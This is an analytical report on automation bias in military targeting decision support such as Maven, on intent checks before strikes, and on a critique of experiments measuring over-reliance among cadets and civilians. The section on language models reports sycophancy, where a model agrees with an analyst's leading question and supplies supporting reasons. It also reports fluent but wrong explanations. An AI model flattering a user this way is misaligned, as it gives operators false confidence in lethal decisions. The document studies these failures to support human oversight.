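# Automation bias in military decision support and intent checks before autonomous action

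## Decision support in military targeting and the meaning of an intent check

Automation bias is the habit of relying on automated output more than its accuracy or the stakes justify. An intelligence analyst shows it when she stops comparing satellite pictures because software has already labelled the vehicles in them. The habit matters more in war than it used to because military staffs now take much of their advice from decision support systems, which analyse information and make recommendations that a person can accept or reject. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists American, Israeli and Ukrainian systems already in use.

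One proposed remedy is an intent check, which requires an authorised person to confirm the purpose and the specific action before the action can proceed. Whether this adds anything to the approvals armies already require depends on what those approvals are and how much of the work leading up to them software now does.

### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the sequence of finding a possible target, checking and approving it, striking it, and assessing the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the American version into six phases, which can overlap and repeat.

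In the first phase, the commander issues guidance on the objectives, the priorities among targets, the criteria for identifying them, the actions the force may take, and who may validate targets or approve lists on the commander's behalf. Everything done later is supposed to carry out this guidance.

Most of the checking happens in the second phase, target development. Analysts study some part of the enemy as a system, such as its fuel supply or missile force, and look for the elements whose loss would matter. Each candidate target gets an electronic folder of intelligence and legal information. If there is a high risk of misidentifying a place, or if it may serve both civilians and soldiers, the commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet it. Vetting is optional because vetting every candidate would overwhelm the agencies. A board or similar body then validates the candidate by confirming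 that it fits the commander's guidance and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the directives on when and how troops may use force.

Validated targets go onto a target list, or onto a restricted list if some limit applies to how the force may attack them. A separate no-strike list holds hospitals, schools, religious sites, embassies and other protected places, which are not targets. Subordinate commands then nominate targets from the target and restricted lists, and the overall commander or a delegate approves a single prioritized list.

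In the third phase, specialists work out what type and quantity of weapons would produce the desired effect on each target, and estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby. Forces are assigned in the fourth phase. In the fifth, units plan and carry out their missions, and in the sixth, the staff assess the results.

According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, staffs usually need 72 to 96 hours to prepare the air tasking order, the schedule of missions for a 24-hour period. For targets that appear too late for that, the Air Force uses a compressed process called dynamic targeting, which has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. "Fix" means confirming what the object is and exactly where it is. In the "target" step, staff choose a weapon, check the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the likely collateral damage, and obtain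 approval. This step has to cover everything that validation and list approval cover in the slower process, sometimes within minutes. The Air Force warns that staff absorbed in the daily routine can lose sight of what the commander wanted, and that the work can then "devolve into blind target servicing".

### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon, now does some of the work in nearly every phase after the first. It grew out of Project Maven, an effort that began in 2017 to bring machine learning into military intelligence. The army's 18th Airborne Corps refined it in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) gives the fullest public account of that work.

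Maven first helps analysts find targets. It draws on commercial and military satellites and other sensors, and its computer vision algorithms highlight images for an analyst to review. It also merges sources. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) lists satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports among Maven's inputs. Later, in the 2026 campaign against Iran, Hudson writes, the military used Maven with Anthropic's language model Claude to process classified intelligence, suggest coordinates and rank targets, though Palantir soon had to remove Claude. Maven then passes the request from analysts to the officers who choose targets, to the units that fire, and back to the analysts who examine the damage. Before Maven, Probasco notes, soldiers did all this by hand, including matching munitions to targets and seeking and granting permission.

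Maven adjusts its interface and the available data to each user's role and clearance. Analysts get highlighted images, and a map shows friendly forces and targets. Tailoring the display this way is sensible for security, but it means that the officer who approves a strike may be looking at a different screen from the analyst who judged the original picture. Maven routes strike requests through the chain of command, where people decide whether to approve them.

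The figure most often cited for Maven comes from the exercises, in which the corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in American history. The comparison covers efficiency, with the corps working on practice targets, and does not show how often either cell chose the wrong target. Army leaders also hoped that firing units would make a thousand good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to strike one. At that rate, a cell of 20 with one person per decision would have 72 seconds for each.

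In September, Pentagon officials said that Maven had over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January, and credited it with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The deputy defense secretary had ordered in March that Maven become a permanent, budgeted programme. The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). That presumably saves money and reduces confusion, but an officer who doubts what Maven shows may have fewer separate systems to check it against. Other countries are buying it too, most recently Poland, whose contract Adamowski (2026) described at the end of November in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*.

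### Recommending a target and attacking one

Maven is a decision support system, which only gives advice, and not an autonomous weapon, which selects and engages targets by itself once someone has activated it. American policy relies heavily on this difference. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover decision support. They think this exclusion is a mistake, and they use a hypothetical case to explain how a decision support system works.

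Analysts ask the decision support system to find and rank targets in an area. It combines intercepted calls, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts from people living nearby, and returns a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks for new options using only aircraft already overhead. The only munition now available has a larger blast radius. An officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer must weigh the extra danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

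This story is fairly reassuring because the system discloses the larger blast and three people think about it. People also make every formal decision, but the software has already determined which objects reached the list, in what order, and which pairings of aircraft and bomb anyone would consider. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". An officer can strike out a bad entry, but she cannot easily notice a fact that never reached her screen.

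If the three people are tired, have a hundred more entries to get through and accept whatever comes up first, the software has in effect picked the target, and the human step adds only a short delay. Hudson makes the same complaint about the familiar assurance that a "human remains in the loop", arguing that someone who sees only the final recommendation, cannot inspect the data behind it and has seconds to decide is not exercising independent judgment. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that the machines may produce output faster than people can verify it.

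Some difference remains, because a person who can refuse sometimes will, and an investigator can later ask that person why she did not. Kahn and colleagues add that critics tend to blame the software for what is human error, unless the staff's own procedures tell operators to follow the recommendation without thinking. That seems right about blame, but it helps less with preventing the next mistake, because the pace of work and the design of the screen limit how much an operator can think, and an operator usually controls neither. One could test how far a staff has drifted toward accepting recommendations without thinking by counting how often anyone rejects one and checking whether the rejected ones were the bad ones.

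### Errors of trust, and who has to act

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a battery fires at a lorry that the software has labelled a missile launcher. An omission error is failing to act because the automation raised no alert, as when a radar crew disregards an approaching aircraft that set off no alarm. Targeting software can lead to both, but omission errors are harder to spot afterwards because nobody records the alerts that the software failed to raise.

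People can also trust automation too little and reject advice that is better than their own judgment, which is called algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Kahn and colleagues also point out that automation bias and algorithm aversion are not two ends of one scale, so reducing a crew's automation bias need not make it averse to automated advice.

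The aim is calibrated reliance, which means trusting a system as much as its actual accuracy in the present conditions warrants. Probasco recounts that soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and had the developers improve it. Trusting it as much in bad weather as in good would have been over-reliance, even if its average accuracy was excellent.

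A second group of terms describes whether a person must act to allow an attack or to stop one. Consent, often called "human in the loop", means the machine does not act until a person approves, as when a launcher holds its missile until an officer turns a key. Veto, or "human on the loop", means the machine acts unless a person stops it, as when a ship's gun fires on an incoming missile unless a sailor intervenes.

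Consent and veto arrangements produce different outcomes when the person is absent, overloaded or confused. Under consent, the system takes no action, which could lead to the loss of a ship, while under veto the attack goes ahead. Automation bias weakens both arrangements because it can lead the person to approve an attack too readily under consent or fail to stop one under veto.

Advance authorisation is approval given beforehand for a class of actions within set limits of target, place and time. For example, a commander might clear pilots to attack any missile launcher in one valley until dawn. Ordinary air operations already use a similar arrangement. Once the commander has approved the missions in an air tasking order, authority to engage normally passes to the crews who fly them, subject to the accompanying rules and special instructions.

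### Approval and the intent check

Requiring consent settles who must approve a strike, but not what that approval means. An officer's approval produces the same log entry whether she means that she has compared the strike with the commander's purpose and found that it fits, or only that she saw nothing wrong on the screen and does not object.

An example in the U.S. Air Force publication shows how a strike on a valid target can defeat the commander's intent. Ground commanders may want a bridge destroyed at a particular moment to trap the enemy forces around it. Suppose a decision support system recommends striking the bridge two hours early because an aircraft with the right bomb is idle. The bridge is a valid target, the coordinates are right, and no protected building stands nearby. An officer looking for a reason to object finds none and approves the strike, which destroys the bridge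 too early to trap the enemy.

In an intent check, the person would instead ask what the commander wants here and whether taking this action now serves that purpose. They can't answer by looking for errors in this recommendation, because its only fault is that the action is the wrong one. They have to learn the purpose from another source, ultimately the guidance the commander issued in the first phase.

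"Intent check" is not a standard term. American doctrine has a similar step called target validation. The Air Force's version for fast-moving situations is the most similar, and covers whether planned targets still contribute to the objectives, whether they are accurately located and how the action will affect other friendly operations. Validation and an intent check differ mainly in who answers and when. In the slower validation process, a board can validate a target days before the strike by comparing it with written guidance. An intent check takes place just before execution, covers the specific action as well as the target, and holds the action until an authorised person answers. Target validation that meets these conditions is also an intent check.

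The word "intent" is ambiguous. Officers use "commander's intent" to mean the purpose of an operation, which is the sense that matters here. The same Air Force publication also uses "intent" for what an unidentified aircraft or vehicle is trying to do, which crews should work out where they can before engaging it. People who evaluate AI use the word for whether a system does what its operators meant. A product that advertises "intent verification" could be checking any of these.

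An intent check compares an action with a purpose using only the facts in front of the person answering, so even a careful check can miss errors in those facts. In February 2026 a strike hit a girls' school beside a military compound in Minab, Iran, and targeting officials appear to have worked from outdated intelligence. A commander who meant to destroy the compound could have sincerely confirmed that purpose. To catch such an error, the checkpoint would also have to show the information's provenance (where it came from, how old it is and who last checked it), and the person would have to read it.

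## Why operators accept recommendations without checking them

Showing an officer the source of a piece of information helps only if she looks at it, and people who could check a recommendation often don't. Psychologists have proposed several causes, and the right remedy depends on the cause. Allowing more time helps an operator who is rushed but does little for one who assumes a colleague has already checked.

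### The recommendation as a shortcut

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, the psychologists who described automation bias in the 1990s, explained it as a mental shortcut. People tend to do whatever takes the least thought, and accepting a ready-made answer takes less thought than working one out. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt (2000) call automation a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb, in this case something like "the system is usually right".

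*Black Box Warning* (2023) quotes Skitka and her co-authors, who argue that automated cues make people less likely to look for other evidence or to think hard about the evidence they have. An analyst who receives a picture labelled "missile launcher" may not open the radar report, and may give the odd shape in the picture less thought than she would have without the label. Sending her more evidence would help only with the first problem.

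In a NASA report, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, Skitka compared how people handled the same events with and without an automated aid, to test whether inattentive people would miss things anyway. Having the aid caused the omission errors, which general complacency could not explain. On events where the aid did not fail, people who had it did slightly better, so removing it would have worsened performance on those events.

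### Attention and the effort of verifying

Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), put more weight on attention. They reviewed research on both automation bias and complacency, which here means monitoring an automated system too little. Complacency appears when operators have several tasks at once and the manual ones draw their attention away from the automated one. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias depends partly on this same shift of attention, so the two overlap.

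*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email that Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, wrote after testing the company's Autopilot. He admitted that he had become so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls, though he presumably knew the system's limits better than most drivers.

Militaries buy decision support software largely to free their staff's attention. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes the hope that staff will spend less time on technical detail and more on strategy and the law of war. Sometimes operators are right to leave the machine alone. In its F/A-18 manual, the U.S. Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. It also tells them to monitor the launch closely,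 which pilots do less well as they become complacent.

People miss errors even when they have only one task, so competing tasks can't be the whole explanation. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked students to search pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others received boards on which a robot had already marked the defects. The robot made no mistakes in the first three rounds, then missed five defects in the fourth. People working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. Yet both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards and took their time. Cymek and her colleagues suggest that people working with the robot kept up the movements of searching but paid less attention to what they saw. The study is small, with 42 participants and five defects, but if they are right,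 a log of the images an officer opened would not be enough to tell whether she examined them.

The systematic review *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) also found automation bias in single tasks, usually ones that involved diagnosis rather than monitoring and in which verifying the answer took a lot of mental work. Targeting includes such tasks. An analyst may only need to enlarge a picture to confirm that a vehicle is a lorry, but to confirm that soldiers still use a particular building, she may need fresh imagery, intercepted calls and somebody who knows the town, and she has to hold all of it in mind at once. On this account, people skip the checks that need the most effort, which are often the most important ones.

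The evidence for this is fairly weak. Lyell and Coiera note that few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment by Lyell, found that harder tasks and interruptions did not change the number of automation bias errors.

### Time pressure

Checking one target leaves less time for the next, and the demand for targets grows during a war. A former senior military official told Defense One, in *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (March 2026), that after about two weeks of any conflict a force is working through its prepared list, and commanders start asking "how fast can you generate targets?" Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's review of medical decision support, summarised by Ethical Psychology (2026), lists time constraints, workload and task complexity as pressures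 on people's mental resources.

One would expect people in a hurry to follow wrong advice more often, and Shaw and Nave (2026) tested a similar idea in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave 485 people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and let them consult a chatbot on six of them. Without telling the participants, the researchers set the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. Some participants had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the rest had no time limit.

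Among people who consulted the chatbot, those with a time limit followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time, and those without one 74.6%. The time limit had a larger effect on how well people reasoned on their own. On the puzzle that everyone had to solve without the chatbot, accuracy was 32.6% with a limit and 46.9% without one, counting late answers as wrong. If this carries over to military work, a rushed operator may trust the software no more than an unhurried one does, but she would be less able to solve the problem herself when the software fails.

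### Responsibility spread across a team

When people doubt one person's judgement, they often add a second person. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) calculates how much this should help. If one inspector finds 70% of faults and a second, equally skilled inspector works independently, together they should find 1 − 0.3², or 91%. A third such inspector would raise this to 97.3%.

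People often put in less effort when they know that someone else is also checking, so their checks are rarely independent. Psychologists call this social loafing. According to Cymek's review of earlier work, people in simulated chemical plants cross-checked automated decisions less often in pairs than alone, and in one study a pair together covered no more decisions than one person did. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to make both omission and commission errors.

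When people check one after another, it seems to matter whether the second can see what the first decided. Cymek had people search images for rare targets in a task modelled on reading mammograms. Second inspectors who couldn't see the first inspector's marks showed no sign of reduced effort, but those who could see them searched for significantly less time than the first inspectors had. Pairs still found more targets than people working alone in both conditions, so a second approver is useful, though less so than if the two checks were fully independent. In the targeting cycle, most later reviewers see the earlier conclusion, and software increasingly does the first inspection.

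### Why a more reliable system can let more errors through

A simple model shows how these pressures interact with the quality of the software. Suppose an operator checks a recommendation only if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance, in her estimation, that the recommendation is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the error, L is the loss from acting on it, and c is the cost of checking. Let d be 0.5, L be 100 and c be 2. If she thinks the system is wrong 10% of the time, checking is worth 5 and costs 2, so she checks. If she thinks it is wrong 1% of the time, checking is worth 0.5 and she doesn't. The break-even point is 4%.

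The table shows what happens to 1,000 recommendations if her estimate is correct.

| Error rate | Value of one check | Does she check? | Wrong recommendations | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | Yes | 100 | 50 |
| 5% | 2.5 | Yes | 50 | 25 |
| 3% | 1.5 | No | 30 | 30 |
| 1% | 0.5 | No | 10 | 10 |

The most accurate system in the table is still the safest. But reducing the error rate from 5% to 3% lets more errors through, because the operator stops checking and the software's improvement is too small to make up for it. The more errors her checks caught, the more protection is lost when she stops. If checking caught 90% of errors, a system that was wrong 10% of the time would let through 10 errors per 1,000 recommendations. One that was wrong 2% of the time would let through all 20 of its errors, because a check would be worth only 1.8, too little for her to make it.

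A higher volume of recommendations can also let more errors through. If a staff trusts the system with a 1% error rate enough to take 10,000 recommendations from it instead of 1,000, 100 errors get through, twice as many as with the 10% system and its suspicious operator.

The worst case is when the operator's estimate of a system's error rate is out of date. If operators believe a system is wrong 1% of the time and it is then used somewhere it is wrong 10% of the time, they don't check and every error gets through. Because they don't check, they also won't find the errors that would correct their estimate. Nicholas Clark, a former special operations intelligence officer, describes in CTC Sentinel (2025) an algorithm for locating buildings and road junctions in satellite images that performed very badly in North Africa when it relied on European data. Trust can also carry over from one product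 to another. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite a study in which drivers who had first used a more capable automated system went on to trust others that might be less capable.

L also depends on the operator's perception. The harm from a wrong strike falls mostly on the people in the building, while the operator has to make the effort of checking immediately. Similarly, the UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters because managers, who were not on trial themselves, believed a faulty accounting system over substantial evidence against it. In the model, an operator who put the loss at 1,000 instead of 100 would check even at a 1% error rate, because the expected gain of 5 would exceed the cost of 2.

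Shaw and Nave ran another experiment that roughly tests the model. They paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, plus an entry in a $20 lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. This gave them more reason to answer correctly and showed them how often the chatbot was wrong. The share of its wrong answers that people rejected rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, as the model predicts, but they still followed more than half. Because the payments and the feedback were introduced together, it is unclear which caused the increase.

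The model treats checking as a choice, but the people who looked at the circuit boards without noticing the defects don't seem to have made one. It also fits omission errors badly. When the software raises no alert, the operator has no recommendation to check and would have to search the whole picture, which takes far more effort. That may be why Skitka and colleagues' training on automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

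The model also holds d constant, although people get worse at tasks they no longer practise. Shaw and Nave point to studies of AI-assisted endoscopy in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to the software became worse at diagnosis without it. Finally, the model ignores the harm that checking can do. An officer who checks a recommendation may reject good advice, and some targets escape while she decides.

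### How doubts drop out of a report

To estimate p for a particular recommendation, a commander needs to know something about how it was produced, but much of that information can be lost on its way up to her.

Suppose an analyst writes that a building is probably a command post, based on two-year-old photographs and one intercepted call. An officer with forty such reports to condense shortens this to "assessed command post". The database has a field for the type of target but none for the analyst's doubts, so the entry reads "command post". On the commander's map, the building gets the same red symbol as a headquarters that a drone filmed an hour ago. Each person removed a few words that the next reader seemed not to need, without lying or even being especially careless.

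A label that leaves out several modest doubts can be very misleading. Say the analyst is 80% sure that the building was a command post, 80% sure that the enemy still uses it, and 80% sure that no civilians have moved in. If those judgements are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, but a display that turns each "probably" into a "yes" presents them all as fact.

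Merging sources can also add false confidence. An intercepted call and a report based on it may appear as two items that agree, although they are only one piece of evidence. Software that combines inputs automatically, as Maven does, could make the duplication harder to see unless it preserves where each item came from.

The example is hypothetical, and it is unclear how often real staffs lose information this way, but the division of labour makes it likely. The analyst who has the doubts may assume that the commander, who approves the strike, will weigh them. But the commander never sees them, and may assume that somebody has already resolved any doubts.

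Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Defense One that writing with language models "washes away signals about who the author is". A reader who knows her analysts can often tell a hesitant newcomer from someone who has studied the area for ten years. If both draft with the same model, their reports may sound equally assured.

### What language models add

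Older targeting software typically produced a label or a score. A language model also produces an explanation, which can be fluent and wrong. In a harmless example from CTC Sentinel, Clark typed "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy cat" into Google, and its AI tool replied that the sentence contains every letter of the alphabet. The familiar version does, but changing "dog" to "cat" removes the only d and g. Clark attributes the error to the training data, where the familiar sentence is so frequent that it overwhelmed the one word he had changed. Intelligence analysts are often looking for that sort of detail, such as the one vehicle that doesn't belong in an ordinary convoy.

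Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, so by the reasoning above, users could catch a smaller share of those that remain. Clark also objects that language models typically give an answer without indicating how certain the answer is, whereas commanders routinely ask analysts how sure they are. A user can ask the model for a percentage, but the number means little until someone has compared such numbers with actual outcomes. No one may have done this for military targeting. An Anthropic official told Defense One that the company's chief worry was that it had not validated its model for compiling target lists.

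Another difficulty is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever is using them. An analyst who asks whether some activity is consistent with a missile unit preparing to move has suggested the answer, and a model that picks up the suggestion will supply reasons for it. Defense One quotes a Princeton paper from February 2026 which found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour worked much like giving people evidence for what they already believed, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". This is worse in one respect than an ordinary wrong answer, because the analyst thinks she has consulted a second source when most of what came back was her own assumption.

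Shaw and Nave coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In their first experiment, 359 people tried the same kind of puzzles. About a third had no chatbot and got 45.8% right. The rest could consult one, and got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% right when it was set to be wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

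That last figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were tempting ones that many people reach on their own, and the people who chose to consult it may have been those who were stuck. The better measure of the harm is the still large fall in accuracy, from 45.8% to 31.5%.

Shaw and Nave consider cognitive surrender broader than automation bias because the person stops deliberating altogether instead of making a particular error. However, their experiments recorded answers and confidence and did not observe whether anyone had stopped thinking. Other researchers would call most of what they measured commission errors, though in these experiments people could question the chatbot as much as they liked.

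The paper's results suggest that users who relied on the AI's wrong answers mostly didn't know they were wrong, although Defense One reported that users rely on its judgement even when they know it is wrong. People with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for people without it, although about half of its answers were wrong. In the experiment with payments, where participants rated each answer separately, they were about as confident on puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong as on those where it was set to be right. An approval step that asks an officer how sure she is may therefore do little to separate good recommendations from bad ones.

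## What experiments show about military and civilian users

To measure automation bias, a researcher has to know what a person would have answered alone, whether the advice was right, and what the person did after seeing it. Suppose a soldier correctly identifies an aircraft as friendly, but the software labels it hostile. If she changes her answer, she makes a commission error. Now suppose she wrongly identifies it as hostile and the software correctly labels it friendly. If she keeps her answer, she may be showing algorithm aversion. When she and the software agree, her final answer is almost no evidence of how far she trusts it. Some of the best-known percentages in this field combine these cases, and the results look rather different when the cases are separated.

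### Simulated flight

Much of the later work builds on an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Eighty students flew a simple simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced each event and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

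The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although checking the gauges or the map would have exposed the mistake. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

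Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the result "should set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. The fuller figures in Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, are less one-sided. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for students without it. Those with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. If it had failed on 20 events instead of 12, and the students had trusted it just as much, the gains and losses would have roughly cancelled out. This calculation weights every event equally, which is reasonable for waypoints but not for air strikes, where one wrong instruction could outweigh many small improvements.

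On average, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy. They guessed that it was right about 82% of the time in both its event announcements and its instructions, when the actual figure for each was 94%. A commander who asked these students whether they trusted the system too much would therefore have been reassured. However, students who thought the aid failed more often tended to make fewer errors.

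To test whether the students had seen the contradictory gauges and ignored them or had not looked, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine an aircraft with an engine on fire. The flight computer recommended shutting down one engine, the gauges indicated the other, and the students learned how reliable each source was. With all this information in front of them, they generally chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* defines "weak" automation bias as following a system without consulting readily accessible contrary evidence, and "strong" automation bias as following it despite knowing of such evidence. Skitka's results point to the weak kind, but the students had exact reliability figures for both sources, which real operators seldom have.

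Mary Cummings, an engineer and former U.S. Navy pilot, applied the idea of automation bias to time-critical decision aids in a 2004 paper, but most of the early evidence came from small groups in aviation.

### Nine thousand civilians identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a military task in a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The samples were representative, except that those in China and Russia covered only urban adults.

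Participants judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They first did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and either 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most of these ten rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. They chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

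The main finding is that people with a modest background in AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn measured background with a single index that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those with a modest background and 16% for those with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. By their account, people with the least background distrust AI, those with a little trust it too much, and those with the most know when to question it.

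That may be right, but these percentages don't establish it, because they count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin, and taking advice is not obviously a mistake for someone who is guessing. The 16% is also less secure than the other two figures, because few participants knew enough about AI to show how experts behave. It comes from a curve fitted to data in which three-quarters of people scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs to 1.

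A smaller result in the appendix is more useful because it separates good changes from bad ones. Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had done poorly during practice, and at the answers they changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong on the AI's advice. About half of these changes were improvements among people with little AI background, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. So people who knew more about AI seem to have been better at judging when to follow its advice, at least on a task they found hard.

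Participants changed their answers most often for the human analyst when the adviser had supposedly had extensive testing and training, but more often for the AI when the adviser was supposedly still in training. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for people who got none right.

### Cadets and civilians on the same task

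In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They describe the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

The main analysis covers only the easier rounds with AI advice. In the harder rounds, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so nobody could verify the answer by looking. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. The paper also reports rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians for what looks like the same behaviour, from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

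The adjustments explain little of the difference between the two pairs. The first pair shows how often people followed wrong advice across all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The second pair uses only trials in which the advice was wrong. The table reconstructs the calculation, assuming that the advice was wrong in exactly half the trials, as it should have been on average.

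| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| People × 5 easier rounds | 1,180 | 3,510 |
| Expected number with AI advice (4 of 9 conditions) | 524 | 1,560 |
| Trials reported | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials with wrong advice (half) | 258 | 796 |
| Times people switched to the wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Model's prediction | 8.3% | 18.2% |

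The second pair of rates is the better guide to what happens when the software is wrong, but both rates are probably still too low. In some of those trials, the person's first answer was already wrong and matched the bad advice, so there was no right answer to abandon. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds (77% for cadets and 52% for civilians), the cadets had about 199 chances to abandon a right answer and did so 20 times, or 10%. The civilians had about 414 chances and did so 143 times, or 35%. These estimates are rough because the real rounds had time limits and partly hidden aircraft, but they suggest that the gap between the groups is wider than either published pair shows.

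### The figure for algorithm aversion

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, and that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice. If true, an army that buys decision support software would lose much of its benefit because officers would reject good advice.

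The figures don't appear to support this. They correspond to 229 trials for the cadets and 718 for the civilians. By the reconstruction above, the cadets received correct advice in about 258 trials and the civilians in about 796, so the paper would be counting roughly nine in ten trials with correct advice as aversion.

Most of the 229 cases counted as cadets rejecting correct advice can't have been rejections. If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, only about 59 of their 258 trials with correct advice began with a wrong answer that the AI could correct. In the other 199 or so, the cadet already had the right answer, the AI agreed, and the cadet kept it. The count of 229 is possible only if it includes these cases, apparently because the analysis treated every failure to switch as a rejection. The paper describes a filter that kept only trials where the advice contradicted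 the person's first answer, but that filter should have removed about half the trials, and the totals are too large for that.

The paper therefore does not show how averse either group was, that aversion was more common than automation bias, or that the cadets' education left aversion unchanged. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. A more basic problem is that the measure includes people who didn't disagree with the AI.

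The cadets' resistance to bad advice doesn't by itself show good judgment, because a person who never changes her answer would also resist good advice. Subtracting the "aversion" counts from the trials with correct advice suggests that cadets switched to the right answer about 29 times and to the wrong one 20 times, compared with about 78 and 143 times for civilians. That would mean the cadets were discerning and not merely stubborn. But the estimate of 29 assumes that the advice was right in exactly half the trials, and an imbalance of ten trials, which could easily occur by chance, would change it to 19 or 39. Anyone with the raw data could settle this quickly by counting only the trials in which the person and the AI disagreed.

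### Why the cadets did better

The difference between military and civilian users in following wrong advice is unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI probably helped, though they accept that they can't prove it.

An alternative explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. The civilians' practice score of 52% is about what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick with their first answer. The difference remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill.

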